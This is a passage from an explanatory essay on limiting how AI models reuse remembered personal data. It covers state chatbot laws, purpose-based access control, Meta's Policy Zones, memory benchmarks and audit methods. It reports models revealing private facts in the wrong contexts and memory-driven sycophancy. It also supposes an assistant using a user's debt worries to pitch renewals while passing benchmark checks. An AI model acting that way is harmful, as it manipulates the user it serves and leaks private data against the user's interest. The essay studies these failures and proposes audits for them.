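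The Act's strict standard applies even when the consumer consents. If the company treated Marta's bad nights as a sign of poor health and used them to sell her a mattress, it would break the law even if she had agreed to it. Her debts are not sensitive data, so the company could use them for an incompatible purpose with her consent. Maryland's rule for such data is closer to California's.

A ban that applies even when people consent will sometimes stop them from getting what they want. Marta sleeps badly and might like to hear about mattress discounts. The company could still offer her a separate service that finds such discounts, and if she signed up, using the information about her sleep could be strictly necessary to provide that service. That seems reasonable, because a person who asks for a sales service knows what it is.

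### State laws on chatbots

As of late August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted state laws on chatbots, a few of them from 2025. Most deal with matters other than the reuse of data. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the laws focus on telling people they are talking to a machine, responding to talk of suicide, and protecting minors. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, also finds that privacy terms are less common than safety terms.

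California's SB 1119 sets the most detailed limits on data. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose death led to the lawsuit over ChatGPT's memory feature. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and its data rules take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that offers a companion chatbot may not use personal information from the chats of anyone under 18 to target advertising at them. It also may not sell that information, or use it beyond what is necessary to provide the service the child requested, keep users safe and the service secure, or meet legal duties.

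Some advertising remains lawful. If a 16-year-old asks about mattresses, the company can show her a labelled mattress ad during that session, because she has expressed interest in a product. It can't use her complaint about a bad night to pick the ad, or save her interest to build a profile. It also can't legally use what she said about money to keep her subscribed, unless a court accepts that selling a renewal is necessary to "maintain" the service.

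Memory of earlier conversations must be off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed to apply a user's preferences, so a chatbot could still remember that a child likes short explanations. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, flattering the child excessively, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

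Marta is an adult, but she could benefit indirectly, because a company that chooses not to determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections for children. It is less clear whether her assistant counts as a companion chatbot, a category aimed at systems that can sustain a relationship with the user. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over in-chat advertising that breaks the rules, but only if the child suffered actual harm, which must exceed $1,000 if it is financial.

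Georgia's *Senate Bill 540*, which also takes effect in July 2027, limits emotional pressure on minors but not the use of chats for advertising. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from feigning guilt, loneliness or distress when a minor tries to end a conversation or delete an account, and from pleading with the minor to buy a premium plan to preserve the relationship. Washington's law bars "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, and people can sue under it, according to the National Law Review.

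Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, protects adults too, but only when they use mental health chatbots. A company may not use what someone types to choose which product to advertise to them or to customise how it presents the ad. No other rule here addresses persuasive personalisation so directly. If Marta had told a therapy chatbot about her nights, the company could not use what she said to choose a mattress to advertise to her or to word the ad. The law does let the company use her messages to decide whether to show her an ad for the chatbot itself.

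## Can a purpose limit be built into an assistant?

Suppose the company whose assistant Marta uses decides to use what she says about money only to help her with her budget. Its engineers have to make the software enforce that limit. In March she writes that she lies awake over two credit cards, and the application saves the note "worried about debt". When she starts a new conversation in June, the application adds the note to the model's context window before the model replies. Later the company may merge the note into a summary or add the conversation to a training set.

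Engineers can enforce the limit at any of these steps, but it gets harder at later ones. At first the note is a single database record with a date and a source. Once the model has read the note, it can affect any sentence of the reply, and after the model is trained on it, its influence is spread over billions of parameters.

### Checking the purpose of each request

Ordinary access control depends on who wants the data. For example, it lets a bank clerk open a customer's file but keeps a visitor out. That check doesn't help Marta, because the same application fetches her note for both the repayment plan and the sales pitch. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, proposed also checking the reason for each request.

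Their method arranges a company's purposes in a tree, from general to specific. Marta's company might use this one:

- Any use
  - Help
    - Explain
    - Coach
  - Promote
    - Subscription
    - Sponsor

Each piece of data has lists of allowed and prohibited purposes. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree of purposes, while prohibiting one also rules out everything below and above it. The system releases the data only if the allowed list covers the requested purpose and the prohibited list does not rule it out. Byun and Li write the permitted set as AIP↓ − PIP↕, where AIP is the allowed list, PIP is the prohibited list, ↓ adds the purposes below, and ↕ adds those below and above.

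Suppose the note "worried about debt" allows Help and prohibits Promote. The permitted set is then Help, Explain and Coach. The system releases the note when the assistant explains interest or brings up the repayment plan. When Marta tries to cancel, the application requests the note for Subscription, and the system refuses. It also refuses a request for Sponsor, so the application can't use the note to sell her a mattress.

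Prohibiting a purpose also rules out the purposes above it in the tree, so that a programmer can't get the note by giving a vague reason. Suppose the company labels the note more loosely, allowing Any use and prohibiting only Sponsor. The system would release the note for Help, Explain, Coach and Subscription. It would refuse a request for Promote or Any use, because either could include selling for a sponsor. If the top of the tree were called "Personalise", a request to personalise would fail whenever anything below it was prohibited.

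The check works only if the stated purpose is true. Byun and Li have employees declare a purpose with each query, and the system verifies that their role permits it. For example, it might accept a particular marketing purpose only from staff assigned a certain task, and only between nine and five. Byun and Li also considered registering a purpose for each program, but warned that this fails for complex programs that use data for several purposes.

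A chat assistant is a program of that kind. In one conversation, Marta may ask about her budget, remark that the subscription is expensive and ask how to cancel. The application properly fetches the debt note to answer her budget question, but the note is still in the context window when she asks how to cancel. The company could prevent this by passing the cancellation to a separate model call that receives only her request and her account details.

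The labels also have to be precise. Byun and Li let a company attach purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry. An assistant needs a label for every fact, so a note that reads "worried about debt and sleeping badly" would have to be split in two. ChatGPT's older list of separate notes would be fairly easy to label this way, but its newer prose profile would be much harder.

### Labels that follow the data

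Byun and Li did not address what happens to data after the system releases it, and an assistant constantly makes new data from old. From "worried about debt" it might infer "prefers the cheapest option", which doesn't mention debt but would be just as useful in a sales pitch. If only the original note is labeled, the company can use the inference freely.

Engineers can solve this with information flow control, in which anything a program computes from labelled data inherits the label. Meta has built a very large system of this kind, called Policy Zones, as part of its Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Meta (2024) explains it with an invented rule that programs may use "banana data" for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. An engineer labels the banana database. When a program reads from it, the system checks every place the program then writes to. If the program writes to a log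 that has no banana label, the engineer must either label the log or keep banana data out of it. At first the system only records such violations. Once engineers have dealt with them all, it blocks new ones.

The main rule is that derived data must be at least as restricted as their sources (Meta, 2025). Suppose the company may use Marta's debt note only for Help, but may use the number of times she opened the budget planner for Help and Subscription. If the application combines them to infer that she opens the planner when she is anxious about money, it may use that inference only for Help. The company may still use the count alone for a renewal reminder.

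Meta applies these checks to millions of datasets and tens of millions of data flows a day. In October, Meta (2025) described extending them to the assistant in its AI glasses. The system records which model the application calls, what it sends and what comes back. A training job that uses protected data can start only if Meta's rules allow all of its data to be used for that purpose. A similar check would stop Marta's company from training a renewal model on budget conversations unless someone first relabeled them.

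Labels can also spread too far, which engineers call label creep. If the application learned from the conversation about debt that Marta likes short answers, that harmless preference would be restricted too. After a year of merging and summarising, almost everything stored about her might have the strictest label. Meta therefore lets engineers reclassify data that are no longer sensitive. Some such procedure is necessary, but it is also the easiest way around the limit. An engineer under pressure to raise renewals could decide that "prefers the cheapest option" has nothing to do with debt. Someone with no stake in renewals should have to approve any such change.

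Meta needed years to fit Policy Zones to its existing systems. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, describes early designs that the company had to replace. One used a single policy for every privacy requirement, and another ran all checks at one point in front of every data store. A new company could avoid much of this work by labelling its notes from the first day.

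These accounts all come from Meta, and they describe how the system enforces a rule, not whether the rule is good. If a company lists advertising as an allowed purpose, the same checks will pass the data to its advertising system.

### Keeping memories apart

A simpler approach is to store memories separately. With project-only memory, the assistant draws only on chats within the same project. If Marta kept her budget in a separate project, the assistant would not use a complaint about her sleep from another chat when helping with the budget. Temporary chats would go further, but nothing she said about her debts in one would carry over to the next.

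Both options require Marta to sort her life into topics in advance, but she mentioned her sleep in the middle of a conversation about money. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the sorting. It put each memory under a heading such as health, finance or housing, and the assistant received all the memories with their headings. Without headings, a memory from one part of a person's life intruded on an unrelated question in 56.2% of test cases, on average across the models. When the sorting model could add headings of its own, the rate fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points.

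Withholding every memory that did not resemble the question worked much better, reducing the rate to 24.4%. But the models then failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%. A company that chose this method would protect Marta from irrelevant remarks about her health but lose much of the benefit of remembering her.

Sorting notes by topic also doesn't limit the purposes they are used for. Marta's debts and a question about the price of her subscription both belong under finance, so the system could supply the note about her debts just when the company wanted to use it in a sales pitch.

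If the notes were stored only on Marta's phone, the company could not add them to a training set or search them for patterns among its customers. But if the model runs on the company's servers, the phone must send the relevant notes with each question, and Marta has to trust the company to discard them. Even a model that ran entirely on her phone could use the notes to sell her a mattress, because the company would still write the model's instructions.

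Marta can also keep a fact out of memory by not mentioning it, if she knows what the assistant is likely to infer. Attribution Shield, the tool Dash and colleagues built to reword prompts, is based on this idea. Before she sends a message, it predicts the note ChatGPT might save, warns her if that note would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. Suppose she writes, "I can't sleep because I owe money on two cards. Which should I pay off first?" The tool might suggest asking whether to repay a card that charges 20% before one that charges 15%. She would get the same advice without mentioning her sleep or saying that the cards are hers.

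Two of the researchers compared the predictions with the notes ChatGPT had saved and rated roughly four in five as highly similar. Each prediction took less than half a second. However, the tool imitates ChatGPT's older memory. It also has to read everything Marta writes, so it should run somewhere she trusts. And it leaves her to protect herself from the company's use of her data.

### Do models use memories only where they fit?

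If notes reach the model, the company may hope that it will use them only where appropriate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using ten invented people, each with about 147 facts in memory. The models wrote messages on their behalf to landlords, doctors, employers and others. A fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. The violation score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them, over five attempts at every task. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that it included.

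| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o had the fewest violations but also left out more necessary facts than any other model. In one of the serious failures, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the state had suspended the tenant's nursing licence. More often, a model kept to the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5's message to a financial aid office, for example, gave most of the financial details the office needed along with some it didn't.

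Telling GPT-5 to protect privacy reduced its violations but also made it leave out more of the necessary facts. Letting a model reason before it answered worked better. In a test on one Qwen model, this reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

Violations also built up with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40, and repeating every task five times raised this to 25.1%. A low failure rate per conversation is therefore not very reassuring. If an assistant misused a note in 2% of conversations, and conversations were independent, the chance of at least one misuse in 100 conversations would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

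*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced RPEval, a benchmark in which models had to decide whether to use a memory at all. In one example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the model should ignore the preference. In cases like this, people made the right choice 86% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, the best of the four models, did so 38% of the time and GPT-5 12%. The researchers concluded that more capable models are worse at ignoring memories, but the smallest model they tested had the lowest score, at 6%.

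Feng and colleagues improved the results by having the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. For example, someone who wanted a strong beat at bedtime would probably have said so. This fixed about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant.

*PersistBench*, which Hannoon and colleagues also used, tested 18 models. The median model let an irrelevant memory affect its answer in 53% of the cases designed to test for this. Its creators searched for cases that would make models fail, so the figure does not show how often models fail in ordinary use. The models in all these tests date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a company can undo an improvement by accident. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness can make a model reveal sensitive memories where they don't belong,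 such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company would therefore need to repeat the tests after every update.

Even a perfect score would not show that an assistant respects a purpose limit. *Memadapter* (2026) reproduces PersistBench's scoring rules, which allow an assistant to use a memory if it "materially improves correctness, feasibility, or practical usefulness" for the request. Marta's debts are clearly relevant when she asks whether to cancel her subscription. An assistant could use them to talk her out of cancelling and still pass, because the benchmark measures whether a memory fits the question and does not consider whose interests the answer serves. Feng and colleagues warn that more precise use of memories could make manipulation easier.

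### What a label cannot control

Labels and separate stores control which data reach the model, but not what the company has optimised the model to do with them. Suppose the system releases the note "worried about debt" for coaching, as it should. If the company chose this version of the assistant because its users renewed more often, the coaching may encourage users to stay subscribed. The assistant might tell Marta that the paid budget planner is her best hope of paying off her credit cards. The request for the note would pass every check, because its stated purpose was coaching.

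Experiments on sycophancy suggest that the arrangement of the data may matter little here. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which a stored belief or preference shapes an answer without the model judging whether it should. In Hannoon and colleagues' tests, sorting memories under headings made it clearer where each belonged and reduced irrelevant intrusions, but the rate of sycophancy hardly changed, from 96.5% to about 95%. Selling is different from sycophancy, but a tendency to sell that a model had acquired in training would probably also survive a reorganisation of its memories.

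The company can also limit what it optimises for. It could choose between versions of the assistant by whether users reached their own goals, and keep renewal figures away from the team that tunes it. To help enforce this, the company could label its renewal records to bar their use in training or selecting the assistant, and a system like Meta's could block that use. This would protect Tomas too. But employees can still notice which version sells better, so someone also has to test how the assistant behaves.

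### Testing for persuasion

An auditor can begin without human volunteers. She creates two invented accounts, identical except that one contains the note "worried about debt". She sends the same cancellation message from each account a few hundred times and compares the replies. If the replies to the account with the note more often stress savings or quote the monthly price before the annual one, the note is affecting the pitch. This test can reveal hidden tailoring, but not whether it changes anyone's mind.

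To find that out, she needs people. She could run the experiment that researchers have yet to carry out, switching memory off for a random half of a group of long-standing subscribers. After discussing renewal with the assistant, they would all rate how likely they are to stay, from 0 to 100. The number of people she needs in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much they vary between people, and d is the smallest difference she wants to detect. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 2 points, she needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people in each group.

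Halving the difference the auditor wants to detect quadruples the sample she needs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points. She would need about 53,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small. She can reduce the sample by also asking for a rating before the conversation. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would cut the sample for a 2-point difference to about 1,250 per group.

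The sample size also determines what she can conclude if she finds no effect. With 2,450 people in each group and no adjustment, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. A result of zero would make a 2-point effect unlikely, but she could easily miss an effect of half a point, which might still be worth a lot to a company with millions of subscribers.

Memory may raise the ratings partly by making the assistant more helpful, so the auditor should run the same comparison with an assistant instructed to stay neutral about renewal. If memory raised the ratings by 5 points under the company's usual instructions and by 3 points under the neutral ones, the 2-point difference would be due to how the assistant uses memory under the usual instructions. Detecting that difference requires four groups and about 19,600 people in all, four times as many as the simple comparison. A cheaper option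 is to study only people who hardly use the service, because better help is unlikely to be their reason for staying.

### Data the model has already absorbed

If the company has already trained a model on Marta's conversations, labelling her notes will not remove what the model learned. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data. The surest method is to train the model again without that data, which for a large model can cost about as much as the original training. Quicker methods adjust the existing parameters until the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

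An auditor can test the result by prompting the model for things Marta wrote, and by checking whether it still predicts her sentences more accurately than similar sentences that were never in the training data. If the model passes, these tests have found no trace of her data, but another prompt might still reveal some. To be more certain, the auditor would have to compare the model with one trained without the data, and the company chose the quicker method to avoid paying to train one.

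Unlearning also works better for removing a fact than a skill. If the company removed Marta's conversation from a renewal model trained on 10,000 conversations, the model would be just as good at persuading Tomas. To reverse the misuse, the company would have to remove the influence of all 10,000, and it might be simpler to delete the model, as the FTC has required in several settlements. The auditor should then test whether the company's current assistant is still as persuasive with people like Tomas, rather than search for Marta's words.

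Stopping the training before it starts is more reliable. In Meta's system, a model inherits the labels of its training data, which is close to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require. But engineers can override the inherited labels by hand, so the company would need to record who did so and why.

### Who can inspect the objectives and the logs

Marta can ask for her data and donate them to researchers, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' study did. These files are good evidence of what an assistant stores, but they would not normally show how the company chose between two versions of its model.

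No one can yet reliably read a model's objectives from its parameters, so the company's internal records are important evidence of them. These records include the model's standing instructions, the ratings or sales figures used in training, the results of product tests, and the log of which notes the application fetched and the stated purpose for each. The company should also keep old versions of the assistant so that auditors can test them.

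Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority order a company to provide information, audit the company, and access its premises and equipment. The authority could use these powers to find out whether the company selected the assistant for its renewal rate, and whether Marta's debt note was in the context window when the model wrote the pitch. Meta's records of model calls suggest that a company can collect evidence of what was in the context window on a large scale.

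A full log would create another copy of everything Marta said about her debts. The company could reduce that risk by recording only the note's number, the time and the stated purpose, allowing access only for audits, and deleting entries after a fixed period. An auditor could then look up the text of a note when she had a reason to, without reading about thousands of other people's money troubles.

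The company could also hire an outside auditor, who might start much sooner than a regulator. But the company would decide how much she saw unless her contract or the law entitled her to the instructions and test results.
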